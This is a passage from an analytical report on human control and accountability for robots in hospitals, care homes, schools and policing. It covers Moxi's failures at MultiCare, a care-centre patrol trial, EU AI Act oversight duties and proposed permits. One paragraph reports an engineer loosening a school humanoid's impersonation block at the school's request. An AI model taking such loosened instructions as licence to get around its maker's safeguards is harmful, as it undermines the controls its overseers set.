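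Nurses at MultiCare, a 13-hospital system in Washington State, had a much worse experience with Moxi. MultiCare introduced the robots in 2023 and had 14 at the peak. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, describes a robot that got lost in corridors, called for help at lift buttons and rolled back and forth between lift doors. It spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. Eventually a handler had to go with it. Lapkin and her colleagues would not trust it with blood samples, because a late sample might be unusable and repeating the test would delay care for critically ill patients.

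At Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, Moxi joined a nurse in a lift and wedged her into a corner, where she was stuck until the robot reached its floor. The colleague who described the incident did not mention an injury. It was still a loss of control, and the 300-pound robot could have hurt somebody. It would have been worse if the nurse had been on her way to an emergency.

Good Samaritan stopped using its Moxi robots in July 2024, and Tacoma General did the same in August 2025. Managers at Tacoma General told staff by email that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". MultiCare's spokesperson said that the cost did not match the use, according to the Nurse.org article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*.

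The financial reason for the withdrawal was probably connected to the robot's failures. Serve Robotics, which owns Diligent, expects each hospital to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year. At that rate, a hospital with 26,000 deliveries a year, the pace of UT Southwestern's two robots, would pay about $8 to $15 per delivery. If nurses stopped trusting the robots and used them a tenth as often, the price would rise to between $77 and $154. One nurse at Good Samaritan said that nurses there used their Moxi to send candy to other floors more than for anything else.

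Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, replied that MultiCare was an important early partner and had helped the company "refine elevator integration". Diligent kept engineers at the hospitals for an extended period, and some of the handlers the nurses remember may have been these engineers. Nurses had also asked why they needed a robot when they already had pneumatic tubes. Thomaz answered that tubes move small items between fixed points, while Moxi can carry bulky loads and make several stops.

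The nurses had their own reasons to dislike Moxi. It arrived at Good Samaritan while they were negotiating a contract and asking for extra staff to cover their breaks, and their union later published a mock obituary for it. But the managers, who had chosen the robot and had reason to defend it, also found that it did little.

It is hard to say whether MultiCare was typical. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they still used it. Five said yes and nine did not answer, so the share still using it could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. One researcher found 19 Reddit users who described working with Moxi, all of them negatively, but people seldom post online about deliveries that go well.

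In spring 2026 or later, Diligent, the maker, reported 1.3 million tasks completed and nearly 100 robots deployed since launch. That was 300,000 more tasks than at least 13 months earlier, which comes to no more than about eight a day for each of 100 robots. Even if half the robots had been retired, the average would be about 15 a day. The two robots at UT Southwestern averaged 36 a day each in their first three months. A hospital that expects to match the showcase sites will probably be disappointed.

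### Studies by outside researchers

There is little research on Moxi, but it is more favourable. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two pilot studies. In the first, deliveries at one site grew significantly over four weeks. In the second, Moxi delivered medicines four times as fast as staff, but the staff's times were anecdotal.

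Georgadarellis and colleagues spent 53 hours watching nurses in a large New England hospital. They had planned to study both how nurses use robots and what stands in the way, but they saw few robots in use and concentrated on the obstacles. They listed 78, including unpredictable patients, staff who fear liability and equipment that nobody puts back. They advise keeping robots in background roles for now, and cite the automated medicine-dispensing cabinet, which stays in one place, as a machine that has succeeded in such a role. One study found that these cabinets saved 32 minutes of preparation and dispensing time per eight-hour shift.

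*New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of how hospital staff experience robots of all kinds. It identified seven types of barrier and seven things that help, and found that organisation, such as a hospital's procedures and workflows, was central to most of the barriers. MultiCare fits this finding in part, since its nurses already had a tube system and saw no need for the robot. But Moxi also had trouble choosing the right lift, which a change of procedure would not have fixed.

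The review covers staff experiences and opinions, so it can't show how often robots hurt patients. Rasmussen and colleagues also searched only one database, in May 2023, before most hospitals could have encountered a robot with a vision-language-action model.

### Two months in a Spanish care centre

Gebellí and Ros (2025), in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*, give fuller operating figures than Diligent or any of the security clients. They put a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a movable head, on a ward for elderly and highly vulnerable patients at El Carme, a publicly owned care centre near Barcelona. The paper lists PAL Robotics, which makes the robot, as an affiliation.

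Nurses helped choose the robot's job after researchers had spent a week driving it around the ward by remote control. It would go from room to room looking for patients lying on the floor and send an alarm with a picture to the nurses' phones. For patients at high risk, it could also report an empty bed or a closed door.

TIAGo worked for five weeks, stopped for three because of a hardware repair and the researchers' holiday, and then worked for two more. It patrolled for 327.8 hours in all, made 641 rounds and inspected rooms 7,656 times. Gebellí and Ros took this as a sign that the system was robust enough for long-term use without a driver. But it raised 225 alarms because it could not get past an obstacle by itself, about one every hour and a half of patrol, and staff fully restarted it 36 times, or about once every nine hours.

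Staff also pressed the emergency button 45 times, mostly to release the motors so they could push a stuck robot back to its charger. Immediate emergency stops were "extremely rare", but Gebellí and Ros don't say how many there were, so the 327.8 hours may have included hazardous events.

All 14 of the robot's fall alarms were false, and it failed to detect a sceptical member of staff who lay down on the floor to test it. It also missed all three falls by patients because it was idle or in other rooms, so better image recognition would not have helped it detect them. On average, it patrolled for 6.7 hours a day and took half an hour to complete a round of twelve rooms, so it was rarely near any given patient.

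Some of the staff liked it anyway. "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can," said the most enthusiastic of them. If a nurse looks in less often because she believes the robot is watching, a patient who falls may lie on the floor for longer. The study did not measure whether this happened, but it could be the most serious risk in the trial, although the robot hurt nobody by touching them in any of the events that Gebellí and Ros count. By the tenth week, staff thought they understood the robot better than their answers to factual questions showed. There had been no significant gap before their training.

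### Surgeons at the controls

Hospitals also use robots that a surgeon steers. With the da Vinci system, which US regulators approved around 2000, the surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments inside the patient. An earlier machine, cleared in 1993, let the surgeon aim a camera with foot pedals. Both are controlled remotely by an operator who is in the same hospital and gives the task her full attention.

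Injury figures for surgical robots would therefore be a poor guide to how well people can control a robot like Moxi. If a steered instrument cuts the wrong tissue, the cause may be the surgeon's judgement, a broken part or unusual anatomy, but the robot did not choose the instrument's path. A hospital could have dozens of injuries involving surgical robots without ever having lost control of one. Patients are also injured in operations without robots, so an injury count means little without the number of operations and a comparison with the same procedure done by hand.

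This difference also affects how people supervise the robots. A surgeon at a console moves the instruments herself, so she does not have to notice after an hour of boredom that something has gone wrong. The nurse in the lift was not operating Moxi, had not sent for it and had no reason to watch it until it rolled in after her.

### Schools

The school district in Salamanca, a small town in western New York, planned to bring a humanoid robot called Sally into its high school in autumn 2026. The district paid the maker, Realbotix, $57,590 for the robot and an AI program, according to Fox News' *New York school pauses humanoid classroom robot pilot* (2026). Sally has silicone skin and movable arms, but its legs do not work. The district wanted the robot to answer questions from pupils learning about robotics.

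Parents worried about pupils' personal data, and the state teachers' union objected that Realbotix has a sister company that makes sex dolls. The state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, noticed that the district had told her Sally would not deliver instruction, while a presentation to the school board called the robot a "tutoring platform". ABC News' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026) reports that the district put the pilot on hold in July. It was still on hold in early August. As safeguards, the district had announced that Sally would keep its data on site, avoid subjects such as sex and violence, and have no access to the public internet.

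Sally was withdrawn for political reasons before it started work, so the case provides no evidence about whether the school could have controlled the robot. The withdrawal may affect other schools. In *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union*, Gould (2026) reports that the union is now asking for statewide rules on AI, with "heightened protections" against humanoid robots in classrooms.

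Altus, a chain of charter schools in San Diego, uses two humanoid robots that run on ChatGPT. It bought them for $500,000. In June 2026, a reporter from Voice of San Diego watched one of them play the inventor Nikola Tesla for two pupils. The robot and the pupils interrupted each other, and it spoke so fast that they had to ask for its introduction three more times. The dean of academic studies called the lesson "clunky" and reminded the pupils to check whatever the robot told them. Altus does not leave children alone with the robots. It has had only minor technical faults so far, but it has no performance data yet.

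The robots' maker had blocked them from impersonating people, in case this led to unsuitable content. Altus asked for the block to be loosened, and an engineer rewrote the instructions so that the robot could speak as Bill Clinton about foreign policy but remain evasive about Monica Lewinsky. People evidently have a fair amount of control over what these robots will discuss, but one demonstration lesson cannot show whether a determined teenager could get around the instructions.

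### How far the record can be trusted

The table sorts the public deployments by outcome.

| Deployment | Injury or near miss | Loss of control | Usefulness | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin garage | None reported | None reported | Found no crime | Did not meet the city's needs |
| New York subway | None reported | None reported | Effect on crime unclear | City gave no reason |
| San Antonio airport | None reported | Trouble finding its way | Slow to answer alarms | Failed a one-month test |
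| Salem garage | None reported | None reported | Unclear | No further funding |
| MultiCare hospitals | Nurse wedged in a lift | Got lost | Nurses seldom used it | Cost did not match use |
| Spanish care centre | No count given | 225 calls for help | Found none of three falls | Trial finished |
| San Diego schools | None reported | Minor faults | No data yet | Still in use |
| Salamanca school | Never started | Never started | Never started | On hold after objections |

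Most of these robots disappointed people but did not endanger them. The most serious known injury at a public institution came from the humanoid's kick at the Xiangyang science museum, and according to the accounts, its operator was at fault. If robots in public buildings regularly ran people down, the reporters who looked for cancelled contracts would probably have heard about it.

Smaller incidents might have gone unreported. The nurse who described the incident in the lift asked for anonymity because she feared retaliation from her employer, and the story came out only because a reporter was asking about Moxi. Hospitals have little reason to publicise near misses, and makers publish figures for deliveries and hours saved, not collisions. Outsiders can use Diligent's figures to estimate how many hours its robots have worked, but not how many hazardous events have occurred, so they can't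 calculate the rate of such events. The Spanish study gives the hours and many kinds of fault, but not the number of real emergencies.

Press coverage also distorts the record in the other direction, because a cancelled robot is more newsworthy than one that carries blood samples for five years. The 13 endings among 21 security deployments are not a failure rate, since some of the contracts are up to ten years old and most pilots are supposed to end. The count also misses many deployments. By the time San Antonio received its K5, a casino operator had already put Knightscope robots in ten properties under a single agreement, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport*. That article draws on the maker's own announcement, so it doesn't show that the robots worked well, but a list that counted each property would have many more than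 21 entries.

Reporters disagree even on simple facts. 404 Media reports that DubBot patrols a downtown park, while Vugrincic, who photographed it at its charger, places it in the garage. Nurse.org says MultiCare had ended its programme by early 2025, several months before Tacoma General's managers wrote to their staff. A researcher who relied on one article per robot would get some cases wrong.

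The record also mostly covers older technology. The robot at El Carme navigated with standard software and a map. It used a trained model to locate people's joints in the camera image, then applied a hand-written rule based on the joints' height to detect falls. None of the security clients has described how its robot's controller works. These cases are therefore better evidence about robots in busy buildings than about learned controllers. A decade of mostly harmless failures by slow, wheeled robots would not show that a humanoid with a vision-language-action model will fail as harmlessly.

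### Whether cancelling a contract is control

Each of these institutions could get rid of its robot, and several did. This is a real form of control, since the definition Manheim and Homewood borrow includes the capacity to "terminate action", and a K5 in a storage room cannot injure anyone. The Dublin and San Antonio cases do not support the fear that institutions will be stuck with machines they cannot remove.

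But the decision to cancel comes far too late to prevent a particular accident. San Antonio took a month to decide, Dublin 291 days and Good Samaritan about a year, while a robot can reach a patient in two seconds. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, closing a programme is oversight, and it protects future patients only if somebody has reported what happened to earlier ones.

Ending a robot contract early can also be expensive. If DubBot and the unused second robot cost the same, Dublin's final bill was slightly more than the price of one robot for a full year, so the city saved nothing by sending DubBot back early. New York paid for months in which its robot stood behind a window. A city that has already paid may be tempted to keep a mediocre robot until the contract runs out.

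Most of these cancellations were easy because the robots were not doing much. Tacoma General's nurses had almost stopped using Moxi before management withdrew it, and they still had the pneumatic tubes. A robot that did its job well and injured a patient every few years would be much harder to give up, especially if the hospital had dismissed its porters in the meantime. To remain able to cancel, a hospital needs enough staff to make the deliveries by hand on the day it withdraws the robots.

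## Who holds control, and who answers when it fails

In a hospital, several people and firms each hold part of the control over a robot. At MultiCare, managers withdrew the robots, but other people had to share lifts with them. The table shows a likely division of control for a delivery robot that, like Moxi, receives new models from its maker. Contracts vary, and the times are approximate.

| Power | Who usually holds it | How soon it takes effect |
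|---|---|---|
| Change the AI model | The firm that trains it, which may not be the robot's maker | Weeks |
| Push an update | The robot's maker | Overnight |
| Set the permitted routes | A hospital manager, often with the maker's engineers | Hours or days |
| Read the full logs | The maker, and the hospital if its contract says so | Minutes or days |
| Press stop | Anyone within reach | Seconds |
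| End the contract | Hospital executives | Months |

The people who can act within seconds know the least about the robot's controller. The manufacturer's engineers know its weaknesses best, but they are not on site. The executives can remove the robot altogether, but they rely on staff to tell them what it has been doing.

One holder of control can also accidentally undo another's work. For example, a manager may choose routes to suit a robot's controller, and an update may then replace that controller. Feng and colleagues describe a separate layer of the robot system, made up of cloud servers that train shared models, collect data from whole fleets and send out updates. A hospital has little authority over that layer, which is outside its building. People with no role in running the robot may also interfere with it deliberately.

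### A nurse told to supervise

Suppose a ward's procedures make the nurse in charge responsible for supervising the delivery robot. On Thursday night the maker sends an update that changes how the robot enters lifts, and nobody tells the ward. On Friday the robot follows a visitor with a walking frame into a lift and pins her against the wall while the nurse is giving medicines two rooms away. As the supervisor, the nurse then has to explain on the incident form why they did not stop the robot.

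She had a duty to supervise and a working stop button, but she did not know about the update, couldn't see where the robot was going and had no authority to take it off the lifts until somebody had tested it. Even if she had been watching, she might have hesitated. The EDPS notes that operators sometimes don't intervene because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. A nurse who stops a robot carrying an urgent blood sample may have to explain the delay without being able to prove that she prevented an accident.

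Gaube and colleagues say that an institution has to set up oversight deliberately, by choosing the people, training them and giving each a defined task. They warn that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. In this example, the hospital could fix much of the problem by requiring the maker to announce updates and by letting the nurse suspend the robot. It would also have to accept that she cannot watch a robot while treating patients.

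### The responsibility gap

If neither the nurse nor the maker could have foreseen what the robot did in the lift, perhaps nobody is to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a general argument of this kind about machines that learn. It can be set out in four steps.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can foresee its behaviour and has enough control to change it.
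2. The maker of a learning machine does not write the rules it ends up following, and cannot fully predict them.
3. The machine's operator cannot predict or correct those rules either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine does harm through what it has learned, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

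The second step of Matthias's argument is largely right about learned controllers, although many robots today learn only between updates. Their makers train and test each new version before deciding to release it, which gives them more control than the argument allows for. The third step is weaker in a hospital, where managers cannot change what the controller has learned but can keep the robot out of the lifts.

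Most critics attack the first step, arguing that people answer for risks they choose to create, even if they can't foresee the particular accident. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible when it bites, even though she couldn't predict whom it would bite. Similarly, a maker or hospital that knows roughly how often its robot goes wrong accepts that risk when it puts the robot to work. If nobody asked for the rate or measured it, somebody can be held responsible for that failure.

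This reply works well for compensation but less well for blame. A court can make a company pay for an injury without deciding that anyone behaved badly. But if the maker tested carefully, the hospital kept the robot to its approved routes, and the robot still hurt someone in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, there may be no wrongdoer to find. The same is true of some deaths from properly tested medicines, yet courts and regulators still assign duties to drug companies.

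A more practical problem arises when several firms supplied parts of the robot and nobody can tell which of them is at fault. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague of the driver. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Better logs would often show who should answer for such a failure, though they would not make the controller any easier to predict.

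### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is at fault, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person the moral crumple zone, a term she developed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

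One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that public accounts focused more on these than on the automation that had left the pilots unpractised and then left them to deal with a confusing emergency.

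Blame was divided in a similar way after the Uber crash in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her case is not a pure example, because she could have braked if she had watched the road. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention during long, uneventful drives.

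The kick at the Xiangyang science museum may be another case. The operator had the controls, but the published accounts include less about whoever decided to rehearse martial arts near a kindergarten group without a barrier.

Elish's cases show that people can be blamed for more than they controlled, but not how often this happens. Sometimes the person nearest the accident is at fault. To tell whether she is, an investigator can ask what she knew at the time, what she was able to do, and who could have prevented the accident earlier and more easily. For the nurse in the example, the answers point to the maker that sent the update and the hospital that allowed it. The EDPS says of automated decisions in general that putting a human in the process should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

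### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and override it. The overseer must also be able to stop it with a button or similar control so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state", a requirement that a humanoid robot would be unlikely to meet if it fell on a patient when stopped.

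The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also recommends built-in limits that the system cannot override. A speed limiter or contact bumper that works independently of the AI is one such limit.

The institution has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that appointed the nurse in the example would probably break this rule if the robot's AI counted as high-risk. The hospital must also suspend a system that it has reason to think is dangerous, and report serious incidents first to the maker and then to the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, but this duty does not give it access to logs stored on the maker's servers.

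None of these high-risk duties is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also removed machinery, which includes most robots, from the products to which Article 14 will apply directly. The table gives the current dates and those of two other laws that matter for robots.

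| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation already requires machines that learn to stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. An outside body must assess safety components that rely on machine learning. Autonomous mobile machines need a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely. The European Commission must now add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as oversight, data and record-keeping. According to Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational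 risks, a manufacturer should then need only one assessment for a machine that might otherwise have needed two.

Commentators disagree about how this change affects safety. The guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that AI safeguards for machines will be unsettled until 2028 and that the new version may be weaker. They are right that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will contain, and this uncertainty is specific to machines. But the duties that machinery lost had not yet begun to apply, and other products must also wait until the same day in August 2028.

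### Robots outside the high-risk rules

AI is high-risk under the Act if it serves one of the uses the Act lists, such as identifying people by their faces or marking students' work. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Many institutional robots meet neither condition.

| Robot | High-risk? | Reason |
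|---|---|---|
| Airport cleaner that follows hand-written rules | No | The Act does not treat rules written entirely by people as AI |
| Delivery robot with a learned controller | Depends on the design | Counts only if the AI affects safety and the robot needs outside assessment; the machinery rules would then cover it |
| Surgical robot whose AI guards against injury | Usually | Medical devices of this kind need outside assessment |
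| School robot that answers questions | No | Not a listed use |
| School robot that marks pupils' work | Yes | A listed use |
| Patrol robot that only streams video | Probably not | An officer interprets the images |
| Patrol robot that identifies faces | Yes, where the law allows it at all | A listed use |
| Bomb-disposal robot driven remotely | No | A person makes the decisions |

The delivery robot is difficult to classify under the July amendment, which excludes AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience but includes any AI whose failure would endanger people. A maker could argue that the robot's learned controller endangers nobody because a separate scanner stops the robot in time. That argument is reasonable only if the scanner detects every dangerous obstacle, including any infusion line the robot could snag.

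For a patrol robot that identifies faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This could protect a cleaner whom the robot mistakes for a wanted man, but EU or national law may waive the requirement for a second person in police work, where such a mistake could do the most harm.

It is also uncertain which updates would bring an existing system under the rules. A type of system already on the market when the rules begin can stay on sale without meeting them as long as its design does not change significantly, although the 2024 Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. After a significant change, the full duties apply immediately. A maker that retrains its controller every month will have to decide, perhaps under a regulator's scrutiny, whether each retraining counts as a significant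 change.

Under the amended Act, a firm that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one takes over the maker's legal duties. The original supplier must normally help, for instance by disclosing known failure modes and allowing tests, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical uses of its robotics models might exempt it from helping. A company that ignored the ban and put one of the models in a hospital robot could then be responsible for a controller it knew little about.

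### Paying for an injury

Product liability applies whether or not a robot is high-risk. Under the EU's new directive, software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured patient has to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

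These rules address much of Matthias's worry, because the maker pays even for a defect it did not foresee. But part of the gap returns in many countries, where a maker can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company might use this defence for a flaw in a learned controller. Its case would be weak if ordinary testing in a hospital corridor would have exposed the flaw, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company tried to find out.

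A claim that the hospital was careless, for example because it ignored earlier incidents, falls under national law. In the United States, state law governs most such claims. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a proposal to adapt an old rule that lets courts infer negligence from the nature of an accident. Under the proposal, if a robot ran over a bystander who was standing still, she would not need to find the faulty line of code. The maker could use the robot's recordings in its defense, which gives it a reason to keep them.

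### Police robots that use force

Police robots that apply force are the hardest case, because the harm is deliberate. In July 2016, a man who had killed five police officers in Dallas was holed up in a parking garage and threatening to kill more. Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, describes how the police chief, David Brown, had officers attach plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drive it close to the man and set off the charge, killing him. As of early 2023, this was the only known case of local police in the United States killing someone with a robot.

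In engineering terms, human control was close to complete. Officers steered the machine and set off the explosive, so there was no risk that control software had been trained to do the wrong thing. There was no responsibility gap either, since the chief had given the order. A grand jury declined to indict the officers. People who think the killing was wrong therefore object to what the police used the robot for, or to a police chief being able to make that decision without rules written in advance, rather than to the robot's reliability.

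San Francisco tried to write such rules in 2022, after a new California law required local governments to set policies on military-grade equipment. The police had 12 working robots that could carry explosives, and they asked for permission to kill with one if lives were at imminent risk and there was no better option. The city's supervisors approved the policy in the first of two votes in late November. After a week of protest, which included a letter from 51 organisations, they withdrew their approval and sent the question back to committee. In Oakland, the police considered firing shotgun rounds from a robot but dropped the idea after a public outcry.

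Carpenter reports that the San Francisco police saw the debate as a distraction from stopping mass shootings. Their best argument is that a robot can go into gunfire in an officer's place. That protection also supports stricter rules. American courts judge police use of force by what a reasonable officer would have done on the spot, and make allowance for split-second decisions in danger. An officer who steers a robot from behind a wall is in less danger and may have more time, so she needs that allowance less.

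The United States has no nationwide law specific to armed ground robots, but the constitutional limits on police force apply to them as they do to guns. Federal law has prohibited armed drones since 2018 unless the aviation regulator authorises them. That prohibition covers only aircraft. In California, elected officials must approve a policy before police use military equipment, and they review it every year. Isaacs and colleagues surveyed the states in 2023 and found very little regulation of ground robots. Only seven states had addressed weapons on drones. Bills on robotic force were then pending in New York and California, and state rules may have changed since. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would not apply to a robot like the one in Dallas, because a person drove it.

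Victims may also struggle to win compensation. Under the American doctrine of qualified immunity, a police officer is not liable unless she violated a "clearly established" right, and courts often look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts. A man who was sitting with his arms raised when police released a dog on him could not rely on an earlier ruling that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down. Cases involving a new type of robot will almost always present new facts. Isaacs and colleagues expect that victims may sue the robots' makers instead, and they propose a compensation scheme outside the courts.

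They would rule out weapons that choose their own targets, and think there is a strong case against arming police robots at all. If a city armed them anyway, they would require operators to try to calm the situation first. They also suggest allowing robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. A supervisor would have to approve each use before the weapon unlocked, and an independent body would review it publicly afterwards. The lock is the most useful of these for control, because an operator under pressure cannot skip it as they could a written rule. It would not have changed the outcome in Dallas, where the person in charge had already approved the robot's use.

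Elected officials can control police robots only if someone asks for their approval. The New York police acquired their Spot and K5 robots without the city council's approval and paid for them with money from seized assets. Isaacs and colleagues recommend that councils authorise narrowly defined robots, so that police must ask again when the technology changes. They also want manufacturers to be able to disable robots that a police force misuses. This would check the police but let a private company switch off public equipment, so someone would have to decide who may give the order.

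### Permits for one robot at one site

Product law mostly covers whether a type of machine is safe to sell, and deals much less with whether a particular robot should carry medicines on a particular ward. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a permit that ties one identified robot to one class of task and one site. A hospital robot might then be allowed to work unsupervised in a storeroom but need a supervisor on a ward. The permit is the last of three stages, after tests of the AI model and an independent assessment of the whole robot.

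The permit limits how much the robot may do alone. For example, a robot that physically assists patients would always need live supervision. A record earned in a hospital would not count towards a permit for a private home. The most original rules concern learning. If a robot receives updates based on data from a whole fleet, as Moxi does, it may not go beyond supervised work unless each site controls which updates it accepts. This would give the hospital a say over updates, the power it most obviously lacks in the first table.

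To move from a provisional permit to an earned one, a robot that works among people in an institution would need at least 400 supervised hours in the task. The limit would be 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. The robot in the Spanish care centre would have failed, because it called for help about 69 times per 100 hours, more than 270 times the limit.

The same 400 hours are weak evidence of safety. At the pace of UT Southwestern's robots, one machine would complete them in less than four weeks. Even if nothing hazardous happened, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one hazardous event per 133 hours. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds are proposals and have not been validated. A permit with these numbers could show that a robot rarely gets stuck, but a hospital would need far more hours, or strong protective functions, to show that the robot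 rarely endangers anyone.

A near miss or minor injury would automatically suspend the permit, and an injury that needs treatment would end it, so nobody would need the courage to overrule a manager who likes the robot. But the rule works only if someone reports the incident. Staff who already fear retaliation, as one MultiCare nurse did, may feel more pressure to keep quiet if one report can halt a popular programme, so the scheme would need to protect people who speak up.

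The site operator and a named responsible person would evaluate the permit, under whatever outside oversight applies. A hospital that has already paid for a robot has a reason to approve it, though an outside inspector could reduce that danger. The named person could also become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the failures of a controller that she had to vouch for but couldn't inspect. She should therefore have the authority to refuse updates, close routes and withdraw the robot, which probably means naming a senior manager rather than the nurse on duty.

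Nobody has tested the scheme in a working institution, and it comes from Wybe Labs, which also designed two of its three stages. It could be expensive, since a hospital with ten robots and three types of task might need 30 permits. A hospital could adopt only the most useful parts. Its next contract could require the maker to announce each update and wait for approval, give the hospital its own copy of the logs, and let any nurse suspend the robot until somebody has investigated what happened.
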